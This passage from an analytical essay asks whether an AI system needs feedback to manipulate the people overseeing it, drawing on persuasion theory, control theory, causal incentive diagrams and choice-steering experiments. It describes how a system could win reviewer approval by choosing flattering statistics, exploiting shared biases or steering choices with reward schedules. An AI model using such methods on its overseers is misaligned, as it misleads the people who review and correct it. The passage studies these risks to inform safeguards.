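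After the training, the judges approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges' acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. It had never received a response from these judges, so what it learned from one group's preferences worked on another. This counts against any version of the argument that concerns only run-time observation. The result is weaker evidence about careful overseers, who would have more than the judges' three minutes.

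### The independent audit

A system may not even need training on approval if it already knows what people approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* makes this point with the example of developers who have tested a transit system on invented cities and must decide whether to trust it with a real one. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the system models people.

They distinguish a good transit network from one that looks good to a reviewer with limited time and information. A system that knows only about transport can satisfy the reviewer only by luck or by designing a good network, so a favourable impression is decent evidence of quality. A system that also knows how reviewers judge reports can win approval by choosing what to show them. If its design leaves the trams badly overcrowded at rush hour, a system that doesn't consider the reader might report crowding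 by the hour or as a daily average. A system that knows reviewers seldom ask for hourly figures, and is trying to get approval, will choose the average. It can do this in its only report, before anyone has responded.

For illustration, suppose that half of 100 designs are good, and that the reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The reviewer approves 45 good designs and 5 bad ones, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose that better presentation raises the approval rate for bad designs to 60%. The reviewer still approves 45 good designs but now approves 30 bad ones, so an approved design has a 60% chance of being good. Approval has become much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the reviewer is no less careful than before.

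Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the system's output and the people auditing it. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers instead of the subject. The student's mark then partly reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject, and this can happen without any contact with the examiner.

The argument has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They expect reviewers to be fooled only to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. How much easier it is depends on what the reviewer can check. If the transport office recalculates the travel times with its own software, a skilfully written report won't change the result. The report might still mislead the office about things no software measures, such as whether residents will accept the construction. Independence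 is also a matter of degree, since a system with no information about what people want would hardly ever produce a network worth approving.

Knowledge of reviewers can even make a system safer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed training AI on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy to predict what people in general would approve of, so that it could avoid plans they would object to. This is close to the predictor that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. Drexler thought that the danger depends on what the system optimises its advice for. If $a$ is a piece of advice, $P(a)$ is the chance that the client accepts it, and $V(a)$ is the value of the result if they do, a system that optimises for results chooses the advice with the highest

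$$P(a)\,V(a)$$

assuming that rejected advice is worth nothing. Drexler would have it maximise $V(a)$ alone.

Suppose the transit system has one plan, worth 100 if the office builds it. The office would accept an honest report on the plan with probability 0.5 and a flattering one with probability 0.9. A system that optimises for results values the reports at 50 and 90, so it chooses flattery. A system that optimises for the result given acceptance values both at 100, so it has no reason to prefer either, and developers would still need to give it some other reason to write the honest one. Drexler also warned that competition between developers may favour systems whose advice is merely appealing.

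The system that prefers flattery only needs an estimate of how likely the office is to accept each report. It could make that estimate from general knowledge, without observing the office's decision. Feedback would help it correct a bad estimate, but a rough one could be enough to mislead the reviewer.

The table below gives an example of each combination of knowledge of people and feedback. Feedback here includes any human response that affects the system's later output, even if it comes through the developers. The argument that influence needs feedback is most convincing for a system that has neither, and fails for one that has knowledge of people and a reason to seek approval. Feedback can also lead a system without knowledge of people to produce misleading reports, because developers who keep fixing the system until its output passes review may stop at a version whose faults they can't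 see.

| | No feedback from people | Feedback from people |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of people** | A transit system that has learned from books how reviewers judge reports, and submits one report | Rosenberg's chatbot, which adjusts its sales pitch to the customer's replies |
| **No knowledge of people** | A theorem prover whose proofs another program checks | A route-planning program that developers keep debugging until a reviewer likes its designs |

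## How much observation adds, in theory

A system that can mislead a reviewer without feedback might do so far more effectively with it. How much more depends on how people respond to messages, which only experiments can establish. Control theory and economics help identify what those experiments need to measure. Both fields have simple models of an influencer and a target. In some, the influencer gains a great deal by observing the target, and in others it gains nothing.

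### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose that the reviewers in a transport office are of four equally common types, and that the system does not know which type will read its report. Information theory measures this uncertainty as *entropy*. If $p(x)$ is the probability of type $x$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) illustrates the unit with coins. Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and tossing a coin that always lands heads has none. Four equally likely types of reviewer have an entropy of two bits, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to tell them apart. If 97% of reviewers were of one type and 1% of each of the others, the entropy would be only about 0.24 bits, because guessing the common type would nearly always be right.

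*Mutual information* is the amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. If $C$ is what the system observes about the reviewer,

$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C)$$

where $H(X \mid C)$ is the entropy that remains afterwards. Finding out which pair of types the reviewer belongs to provides one bit, and finding out the exact type provides two. Unreliable clues provide less than one might expect. If a yes-or-no question could equally well go either way, a clue that is right nine times in ten provides only about 0.53 bits.

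### A limit on what a sensor can add

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd used these quantities to compare open-loop and closed-loop controllers. In their model, something starts in a random state $X$, a controller acts on it once, and it ends in a state $X'$. The model treats the controller's measurement, which may be imperfect, and its choice of action as a single variable, $C$. An open-loop controller measures nothing, so $I(X;C) = 0$.

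They score a controller by how much it reduces entropy, $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$, because control usually means getting from a wide range of starting conditions to a narrow range of results, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Their theorem is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

A controller with a sensor can remove at most as much entropy as the best action could remove without one, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$, plus the information the sensor provides, $I(X;C)$. This is because observation reduces the uncertainty about the state from $H(X)$ to $H(X \mid C)$, a drop of $I(X;C)$. The controller is then in the same position as an open-loop controller that began with a better idea of the state, so its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ more. Anyone who doesn't know what the controller observed is at least as uncertain about the final state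 as the controller is, so averaging over the possible observations cannot raise the total entropy removed.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a fixed probability for each, a fixed set of actions and a single round of observing and acting. It gives an upper limit on how much observation can add, and a badly designed controller can fall short of that limit by failing to use what it learns.

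Now suppose the four types of reviewer want a new tram line to run north, east, south or west, and the system is trying to get everyone to want north. Each message it can send turns every reviewer's preference clockwise by the same amount: not at all, a quarter turn, a half turn or three quarters. This is an unrealistic form of persuasion, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Without a sensor, the system achieves nothing, because the reviewers are still spread evenly over the four directions after any turn. With a one-bit sensor, it can distinguish reviewers who want north or east from those who want south or west. It leaves the first group alone and gives the second a half turn, so every reviewer now wants north or east, and the entropy falls from two bits to one. With a full sensor, it can turn every reviewer to north, which reduces the entropy to zero.

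If the system also has a message that convinces everybody, such as news that the land to the north is free, it removes both bits of uncertainty without observing anyone, so a sensor adds nothing. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point with a controller that can only flip a single bit or leave it alone. The controller needs information about the bit only because neither action takes both states to the same one. If it could reset the bit to zero, it would need no information.

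This exposes an assumption in the argument that influence needs feedback, namely that any message that wins over one reviewer loses another. A message that exploits a shared vulnerability breaks that assumption, because it brings people who started with different views to the same conclusion.

Touchette and Lloyd summarise their theorem by saying that each bit of information can reduce entropy by at most one extra bit, but this summary needs qualifying. Suppose two of the four types of reviewer care about cost and two about comfort. A report about cost convinces both cost-minded types but leaves the other two with different objections, one to crowding and one to noise. A report about comfort does the reverse. With either report, half of the reviewers approve and a quarter raise each objection, so entropy falls by only 0.5 bits, from 2 to 1.5. If a one-bit sensor reveals whether the reviewer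 cares about cost or comfort, the system can always send the report that convinces them. This removes all 2 bits, so one bit of observation adds 1.5 bits of control.

The theorem still holds because of how it defines the open-loop term. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ as the largest reduction that any action could achieve from *any* starting mix of states, not just the actual one. If all the reviewers were cost-minded, the cost report would remove a full bit, so the open-loop term is 1 bit. Adding the observation's 1 bit gives a limit of 2 bits. An observation can therefore add more than its size in bits to what the system could actually have achieved without a sensor.

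| What the messages do | Bits removed with no sensor | With a one-bit sensor | With a full sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn every reviewer by the same amount | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Convince every reviewer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Convince one half of the reviewers or the other | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The open-loop term can also be negative. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller that repeatedly applies a simple formula with chaotic results. Small differences between starting points grow at every step, whichever of the available actions the controller takes. At one of the settings they tested, uncertainty grew by about 0.59 bits per step, so a controller needed at least that much new information per step to keep uncertainty from growing. Long conversations may be somewhat similar. A system could plan its opening message in advance, but by the twentieth exchange the reviewer might have raised any of a huge number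 of points, and a script would probably be useless. This supports the view that feedback matters much more for long interactions than for a single report.

However, when a controller measures and acts repeatedly, each measurement adds only the information that the controller could not have inferred from earlier ones (Cao and Feito, 2012, *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*). If a reviewer complains about the budget in three successive messages, the second and third add little to the first.

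### Certainty is not success

Low entropy means only that the result is predictable. A clumsy report that made all four types of reviewer reject the plan would remove two bits of entropy and score as well as a report that made them all approve it.

Successful manipulation can also raise entropy. Suppose every reviewer is certain to reject a plan, so the entropy of the decision is zero, and a misleading report then persuades half of them to accept it. The entropy rises to one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision, even though the report succeeded from the system's point of view. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. That is reasonable for keeping a machine steady, but less so for persuading reviewers who are certain to refuse. In their longer paper, they note that other applications may need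 other measures, such as the distance from a target.

The value of information also depends on how the benefit is measured. Cao and Feito describe a device that pushes microscopic particles in one direction by switching a force on and off according to where the particles are. The extra power from feedback is at most proportional to the information the device receives per step. The limit on the extra flow of particles is proportional to the square root of that information, so the limit for a hundredth of a bit is a tenth of the limit for a full bit. These results don't directly tell us about people, but they suggest that a channel that carries very little information is not necessarily of little use.

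An overseer's position is easier to describe in terms of success rates. Let $p(t)$ be the proportion of reviewers of type $t$, and let $a(m,t)$ be the probability that a reviewer of that type approves the plan after message $m$. A system that has to send everyone the same message can achieve at best

$$\max_m \sum_t p(t)\,a(m,t)$$

whereas a system that knows each reviewer's type can achieve

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\max_m a(m,t)$$

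The second figure can't be lower than the first, and the gap between them is the most that knowing the reviewer's type can add.

Suppose there are four messages, each suited to one type of reviewer. A message wins approval from 80% of the reviewers it suits and 40% of the rest. Sending everyone the best single message gets an approval rate of 50%, and matching the message to the reviewer gets 80%. If a sensor reveals only which pair of types the reviewer belongs to, the system can reach 60%, because it still has to guess within the pair. The first bit therefore adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 20, although both carry the same amount of information.

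If messages won over 75% of the reviewers they did not suit, instead of 40%, the best single message would win over about 76% of reviewers, and knowing a reviewer's type would add less than four percentage points. The gap measures only how much people differ in which message works best on them. If one reviewer accepts almost anything and another almost nothing, but the same report is the best choice for both, a system gains nothing by finding out which of them it is dealing with.

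These formulas assume that the system knows how well every message works on every type. A system that doesn't may start with a poor message, and feedback can then be worth more than the gap because it also teaches the system what works. But the system could learn this from earlier reviewers, published experiments or the ratings that developers used in training, instead of from the current reviewer.

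### Persuading a rational judge

In these examples, a reviewer responds to a message in a fixed way and never asks why the system sent it. A more careful reviewer might allow for the system's motives, but Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this doesn't always remove the danger of a fixed message, even when the reviewer is perfectly rational.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and before seeing any evidence puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law honestly report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

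Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Exactly half of those 60 are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and in the model an indifferent judge convicts. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them. The conviction rate rises to 60%, although everyone involved knows that 70% of the defendants are innocent.

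The prosecutor cannot do better. Evidence may raise or lower a rational judge's estimate of the probability of guilt, but the estimate must still average 0.3, its starting value. Since the judge convicts only when the estimate is at least 0.5, the conviction rate can be at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The evidence doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. They are right in 70 cases out of 100 (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), and acquitting everyone without any evidence would also have been right in 70. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the prosecutor probably hasn't manipulated anyone, since the judge knows how the investigation works. The prosecutor still has a large influence, and it is entirely open-loop, because the prosecutor chooses the investigation beforehand and never has to see how the judge reacts.

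A transit system could do something similar if it could choose which test its designs had to pass. Suppose 30 of 100 designs are good, and the office approves any design that is at least as likely to be good as bad. The system could propose a crowding test that all 30 good designs and 30 of the 70 bad ones would pass. Even if the office knew exactly how lenient the test was, it would approve all 60, because a design that passed would be as likely to be good as bad.

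Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor being unable to distort or hide the findings afterwards. Without that commitment, a rational judge would trust a favourable report less. An AI system's reports may not meet this condition, since a reviewer usually can't tell how the system selected its evidence. That helps a suspicious reviewer, who can discount the report, but leaves a trusting one worse off than the judge.

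The result also depends on the judge having to choose between two options. If the judge instead imposed a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted the largest possible fines, the choice of investigation would not change the average fine, because the judge's average belief would still be 0.3. An office that has to accept or reject a plan is therefore more exposed to this kind of influence than one that can adjust its response in proportion to its belief.

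The prosecutor does need to know two things about the judge: the starting belief of 0.3 and the threshold of 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a judge with private information or preferences that the prosecutor can't see, in which case the prosecutor averages over the possibilities. Suppose half of all judges convict at a probability of 0.5 and the other half require 0.75. If the prosecutor knows which kind of judge is presiding, the best conviction rate is 60% with the lenient judges and 40% with the strict ones, or 50% on average. If not, the best choice is to satisfy the strict judges every time, with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to the 30 guilty ones and only 10 innocent ones. All the judges convict those 40, so the rate is 40%. Not knowing the judge's threshold therefore lowers the average conviction rate by ten percentage points, but the rate is still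 well above the 30% that a fully accurate investigation would produce.

### Learning about the receiver

A prosecutor who knows nothing about what judges are like has more to gain from watching them. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a sender who faces a receiver of unknown type in each of $T$ rounds. The sender knows which types are possible and what each wants, but not which will appear. An adversary fixes the sequence of types in advance, so the sender can't rely on any pattern. After each round, the sender learns the receiver's type or, in the harder version, only what the receiver did.

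They measured performance by *regret*, the difference between what the sender achieved and what the best single policy, chosen with the whole sequence of types known in advance, would have achieved over the same rounds. Their method guarantees an average regret per round that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ when the sender learns each type afterwards, and in proportion to $1/T^{1/5}$ when the sender sees only actions. Reducing the guaranteed regret tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many rounds in the first case and 100,000 times as many in the second. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) later improved the guarantees, with a total regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

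These learners are guaranteed to catch up with the best *single* policy of a sender who knows the mix of receivers and treats them all alike, but not to match a sender who recognises each receiver. With the lenient and strict judges above, feedback would eventually bring a prosecutor who didn't know the mix of judges close to a conviction rate of 40%, but not necessarily to 50%. A prosecutor who already knew that half of the judges were strict could have achieved the 40% rate from the first case, without any feedback.

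In this setting, then, feedback substitutes for knowledge of people in general. This is a problem for the claim that generic concepts are harmless until a system can observe someone, because good generic knowledge would let the system skip the learning. The best policy may still be too hard to compute. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that even approximating it is NP-hard when the sender knows how common each type is, so probably no efficient method works for every large problem of this kind.

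Other researchers have assumed that the sender knows less. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) points out that the sender in the 2020 model still needs a list of the possible types, their preferences and the probabilities of the facts at issue. It drops the assumption that the sender knows the receiver's preferences. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, studied a receiver who also consults a source that the sender can't see. In their example, customers of an online marketplace read an independent review site before they buy. The marketplace learns whether a customer buys, but never what the customer has read.

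Vurankaya and Topcu's method lets the sender work out from these yes-or-no decisions how informative the hidden source is. The sender varies how strongly its messages favour a product and looks for points where buying suddenly becomes more or less common. Each point reveals one of the signals that customers get from the review site. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows at most roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average per round falls as $1/T^{1/4}$, and a tenfold reduction takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The hidden source must work the same way throughout, and the sender must know how customers weigh the evidence. A single reviewer who sees a few reports a month would provide far too few decisions, but a product with millions of users might provide enough.

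The method also has two phases. The sender first experiments, then computes a policy and keeps to it for the remaining rounds. Cutting off its view of the customers after the first phase would not reduce its influence, as long as the customers and the review site stayed the same. For an AI system, the experimental phase could be its training or the deployment of an earlier version.

An influencer might not have to experiment on real people. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) models a seller who has limited information about a buyer but can put a set number of questions to a simulation of that buyer before choosing a policy for what to tell them. The paper gives customer surveys, user studies and recent advances in AI as motivation, and also considers simulations that are only approximately right. The seller still needs information from somewhere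 to simulate a particular buyer, but can do the trial and error in private. A system with a good simulation of its reviewer could try a hundred reports on it and submit only the one that worked best.

### Incentives do not need a return channel

All these models assume that the sender wants something from the receiver. Cutting off observation might be a stronger safeguard if it also removed a system's reason to influence its reviewer. The causal influence diagrams introduced earlier can show whether it does.

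In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw an arrow into the decision from each variable that the system observes before deciding. The other arrows represent causal effects. In the transit example, the report and the reviewer's type both affect the reviewer's opinion, which determines approval, the utility that the system tries to maximise.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to higher utility. To make this precise, Everitt and colleagues imagine changing one thing at a time. Let $U$ be the utility when the system follows an optimal policy, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if the variable $X$ alone behaved as though the system had made some decision $d$, with everything else left as it was. The incentive exists if, given what the system has observed, every optimal policy satisfies

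$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The reviewer's opinion lies on such a path, but the reviewer's type does not, because no report can change it.

The criterion does not require the system to observe the variable. The diagram needs no arrow from the opinion back to the report, and a diagram with a single decision cannot contain one, because the reviewer forms the opinion after the system has written the report. Blocking the reviewer's replies therefore leaves the incentive in place. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hypothesised that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

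Their framework has a separate concept for observation, the *value of information*. A variable has value of information if the system could achieve a higher utility by observing it before deciding. The reviewer's type has it, since observing the type in the example with four messages raises the approval rate from 50% to 80%. Hiding the type removes that gain, but the system still has the same reason to send whichever report gets it to 50%.

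To remove the incentive, developers have to break the path to the utility. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It may benefit from making users more emotional if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. Their solution is to reward it for the clicks a separate model predicts from what users were like before the system influenced them. The system then gains nothing by changing users' opinions, but it still has a reason to recommend posts they would like. This works only if the separate model accurately predicts the original users' behaviour and its predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier recommendations. Developers could make a similar change to the transit system by rewarding it for travel times that the office calculates independently, rather than for approval. The reviewer could then talk to the system for an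 hour without that reward giving it a reason to steer the conversation.

Under this criterion, a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is or whether it exists under the actual numbers. If every reviewer approved every plan, for instance, the path would be there but the system would gain nothing by influencing anyone. Drawing the diagram also requires knowing the causal relationships, and the proofs cover only a single decision. Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, which would extend the method to a conversation but give less detail about what happens within it.

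An incentive is also different from an ability. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, argues that a system should be said to have an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence that variable within the model. The 2021 criterion meets this condition by requiring a path that starts from the decision. But it counts a variable as controllable whenever the decision has some effect on it, and it is based on what an optimal policy would do, which a real system may not have learned. If developers rewarded Holliday's route-planning network for approval but never let it find out which plans reviewers had approved, the diagram would contain the path, but the network would have no way to learn that reviewers like coloured maps.

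Run-time observation mostly affects a system's ability to influence its overseers, and that ability has other sources. Without it, a system that already knows which report works best on most people loses only the advantage of fitting the report to the individual reviewer. That advantage could be closer to 30 percentage points or to four, depending on how differently real people respond to the same message.

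## Laboratory experiments with fixed and adaptive influence on choice

Researchers tested fixed and adaptive influence on the same simple game, and the best adaptive program beat the best fixed schedules by about five or six percentage points. Players chose between two options a hundred times, and each competing team tried to make them favour one of the options without their noticing. Researchers could therefore compare both kinds of influence on the same scale and with the same kind of player, although clicking for pennies is not much like reviewing a transit plan.

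### One hundred choices and fifty rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition and set out its rules. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning are better tools for shaping people's choices than the rules of thumb that psychologists and nudge designers use.

In each of 100 trials, a player chooses between two options and learns whether the chosen one paid a reward. The player never learns what the other option would have paid. A reward schedule determines whether one option, both or neither will pay on each trial, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the session. One option is the target, and a schedule's score is the percentage of trials in which the player chooses the target. A schedule with no influence scores about 50%.

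The rule about equal numbers prevents a team from putting every reward on the target, which would give players a good reason to prefer it. A team controls only the timing of the rewards, but it can still make one option look better, because players see a reward only if they click on an option while it holds one.

Teams could enter two tracks. In the static track, they submitted a complete list of rewards in advance, and every player assigned to that schedule faced the same list. The rules permit

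$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

such lists. In the dynamic track, teams submitted a program that saw the player's choices so far and placed the rewards for the next trial accordingly. A static schedule is therefore open-loop influence and a dynamic one is closed-loop. The player gets feedback in both tracks, and the difference is whether the influencer does.

The Choice Engineering Competition recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each player faced a single schedule and earned 40 cents plus one cent for every reward found. The competition chose the winners using successive rejects, a method that drops the weaker schedules as results come in and assigns more players to the stronger ones.

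Even the teams in the static track had some information about how people respond, because Dan and Loewenstein had already tested 400 people on various fixed schedules and gave all entrants the data. These teams could therefore design a schedule using other people's reactions, but not those of the person they were trying to influence.

### A pattern that stops when the player leaves

An algorithm called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", won the dynamic track. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how it works. The algorithm's designers assumed that people enjoy discovering and following a pattern, dislike seeing it break, and test their guesses about it by looking for confirmation.

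RaCaS first rewards every second click on the target. After a few repetitions, the player will probably expect a reward on the second click. From the twelfth trial, each reward takes three clicks, so the player has a new pattern to work out. The number of clicks needed for each reward keeps rising until the middle of the session, then falls.

| Trials | Clicks on the target that pay |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second |
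| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

If the player tries the other option, the sequence stops and restarts only when the player has gone back to the target and seems committed to it. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, RaCaS switches to an easier version of the pattern to draw the player back in.

The algorithm must also assign 25 rewards to the other option. It places them on trials when the target also has a reward and the player expects it. The player chooses the target, collects the reward and doesn't learn that the other option had one too. RaCaS leaves any remaining rewards until the last trials, when a player who has come to prefer the target is unlikely to try the other option.

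In RaCaS, the program has to observe players to count their clicks and notice when they leave the target. But for a player who never leaves, the sequence depends only on the trial number, so a fixed list could give that player exactly the same experience. Observation adds only a way to respond to players who leave the target.

The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target over the other option 69.8% of the time on average. Its two slightly different versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%. Players who seldom tried the other option found few of its rewards, so it seemed unrewarding, which gave them a reason to try it even less. On average, about three quarters of the rewards players found came from the target.

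Players found slightly fewer rewards as a result. Those who split their choices fairly evenly while facing RaCaS found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. Overall, players facing RaCaS did no better than if they had clicked at random. This probably counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, since nobody told the players that a program was steering them, although each lost only a few cents.

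Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show why the pattern worked. Players may have liked being able to predict the rewards, felt in control of them, or preferred the option that seemed less risky. The players' one-sided experience of the rewards must also account for part of the effect.

### How much of the effect needed no observation

The same team had also entered fixed schedules. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its members, the best of them got players to choose the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the winner of the static track. The share of RaCaS's effect that the team could achieve without observing the player was therefore about

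$$\frac{64 - 50}{69.8 - 50} = \frac{14}{19.8} \approx 0.71$$

or 71%. Observation would account for the remaining 5.8 percentage points at most, if nothing else had differed between the two designs.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared each version of RaCaS with the top fixed schedule. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other, so the fixed schedule's share of the effect could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

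A bigger problem is that the team changed its psychological principle as well as adding feedback. Its fixed schedules clustered the target's rewards early, to make a good first impression, and put off most of the other option's rewards until the end. They also hid rewards by exploiting people's tendency not to switch immediately after a win. RaCaS relied mainly on the lengthening pattern. Perhaps that pattern would have beaten early rewards even in a fixed schedule, in which case observation contributed less than 5.8 points. Observation could also have contributed more, since an adaptive program built on early rewards might have scored higher than RaCaS, and part of the pattern's appeal may depend on its stopping when the player leaves, which is impossible in a fixed schedule. Testing a fixed schedule with the same lengthening pattern would help settle this, but the team's own fixed entries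 did not use one.

The other adaptive entries suggest that observing players' choices does not help much by itself. They had the same access to those choices as RaCaS, and all of them scored lower. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared RaCaS with the top fixed schedule to show that it beat every competitor, which suggests that this schedule came second overall and that the other adaptive programs did no better than it. An adaptive program can always ignore what it observes and play the best fixed schedule, so the teams that did worse than that schedule must have used their observations badly.

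RaCaS's designers got their main idea from watching people before the competition. When they tested their fixed schedules on colleagues in the laboratory, the colleagues kept saying that they had worked out the logic or knew how to get the rewards. The designers concluded that players were attracted by the feeling of understanding the pattern, and built RaCaS around that idea. In an AI system, the corresponding feedback would come through the outer loop, in which developers test and revise versions, so blocking run-time observation would not affect it.

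### The right model and the wrong one

Dan and Loewenstein's announcement included a comparison between fixed and adaptive schedules that avoids the change of principle, though the player was a computer program. The program used Q-learning, a popular model of how people and animals learn from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of how well each option pays and usually, but not always, chooses the one with the higher estimate. In the standard form of the model, after each choice it updates the estimate $Q$ for the chosen option:

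$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the chosen option gave a reward and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each outcome changes the estimate. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.4 after one unrewarded click. The estimate for the unchosen option does not change. A designer who knows this can keep one option's estimate low by placing its rewards on trials when the learner is unlikely to choose it.

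Dan and Loewenstein used a computer to search for schedules that would work best on a Q-learner. They also made schedules for a different learning model, CATIE, and tried these on the Q-learner. For comparison, they included a rule-of-thumb schedule that put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last.

| How they designed the schedule | Target choices, fixed schedule | Target choices, adaptive schedule |
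|---|---|---|
| For a Q-learner (the right model) | 64% | 70% |
| For CATIE (the wrong model) | 53% | 52% |
| By rule of thumb | 55% | Not tested |

With the right model, the fixed schedule achieved 14 percentage points, 70% of the adaptive schedule's 20. The figure from the human experiment was 71%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since the two comparisons share little except the rules of the game.

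The results for the wrong model are more relevant to the argument that influence needs feedback. A fixed schedule with the right model moved the learner by 14 points, while an adaptive schedule with the wrong model moved it by only two, even though it received every choice the learner made. In this simulation, knowing how the learner learns mattered far more than observing its choices. However, the adaptive schedule could not revise its model during the game. A system that could infer from the choices that the learner did not follow CATIE might have recovered, but it might have needed much of the session to do so, because a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information.

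CATIE is a model of choice named for the tendencies it combines, which are Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. A CATIE learner sometimes repeats its last choice, sometimes follows a recent trend in the rewards and sometimes explores at random. Otherwise it judges an option by how well it paid on earlier occasions when the recent results looked the same. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reported that schedules designed with a mathematical model were the most successful in the competition. Hebrew University's announcement, *Beyond intuition* (2025), identifies the winner as a schedule designed for CATIE, which did significantly better on people than schedules designed for Q-learning or by intuition alone.

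This result applies only to the static track, since RaCaS scored higher than any fixed schedule without using a mathematical model of the player. Even among the fixed schedules, the advantage of modelling may have been modest. The RaCaS team also designed its best fixed schedule by intuition, and the team says its score was not statistically different from the winner's. Both findings can be true if the CATIE schedule clearly beat the intuitive entries as a group but not the best of them.

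The CATIE schedule worked without information about individual players. Every player got the same list, which relied only on a model of how people in general learn from rewards. That model, CATIE, is a generic human concept, though a much more detailed one than the knowledge that passengers dislike changing buses.

### Adversaries trained on other people's choices

An AI system can find schedules like these without a human designer. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained neural networks, which they called adversaries, to steer people in three tasks. An adversary needs far more practice than human volunteers could provide, so the researchers first trained another network, the learner model, to predict what people would do in the task. Each adversary practised on the learner model, and was rewarded whenever the model did what the researchers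 wanted, before they tried it on people. The three tests differed in what the adversary could observe.

| Task | People whose data trained the learner model | What the adversary observed | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | 484 | Every choice | 157 | 70% chose the target |
| Go/no-go | 770 | Nothing | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 |
| Trust game | 232 | Every investment | 209 and 155 | Higher profit, or fairer shares |

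The choice task followed the competition's rules, with 100 trials and 25 rewards for each option, and the data for the learner model came from Dan and Loewenstein's earlier experiments. During the test, the learner model updated a running summary of the player's history after each choice but made no choices itself. The adversary used this summary to decide where to put the next rewards. On average, players chose the target 70% of the time. This was very close to the result for RaCaS, although two researchers designed RaCaS by intuition and the adversary learned its strategy through automated practice.

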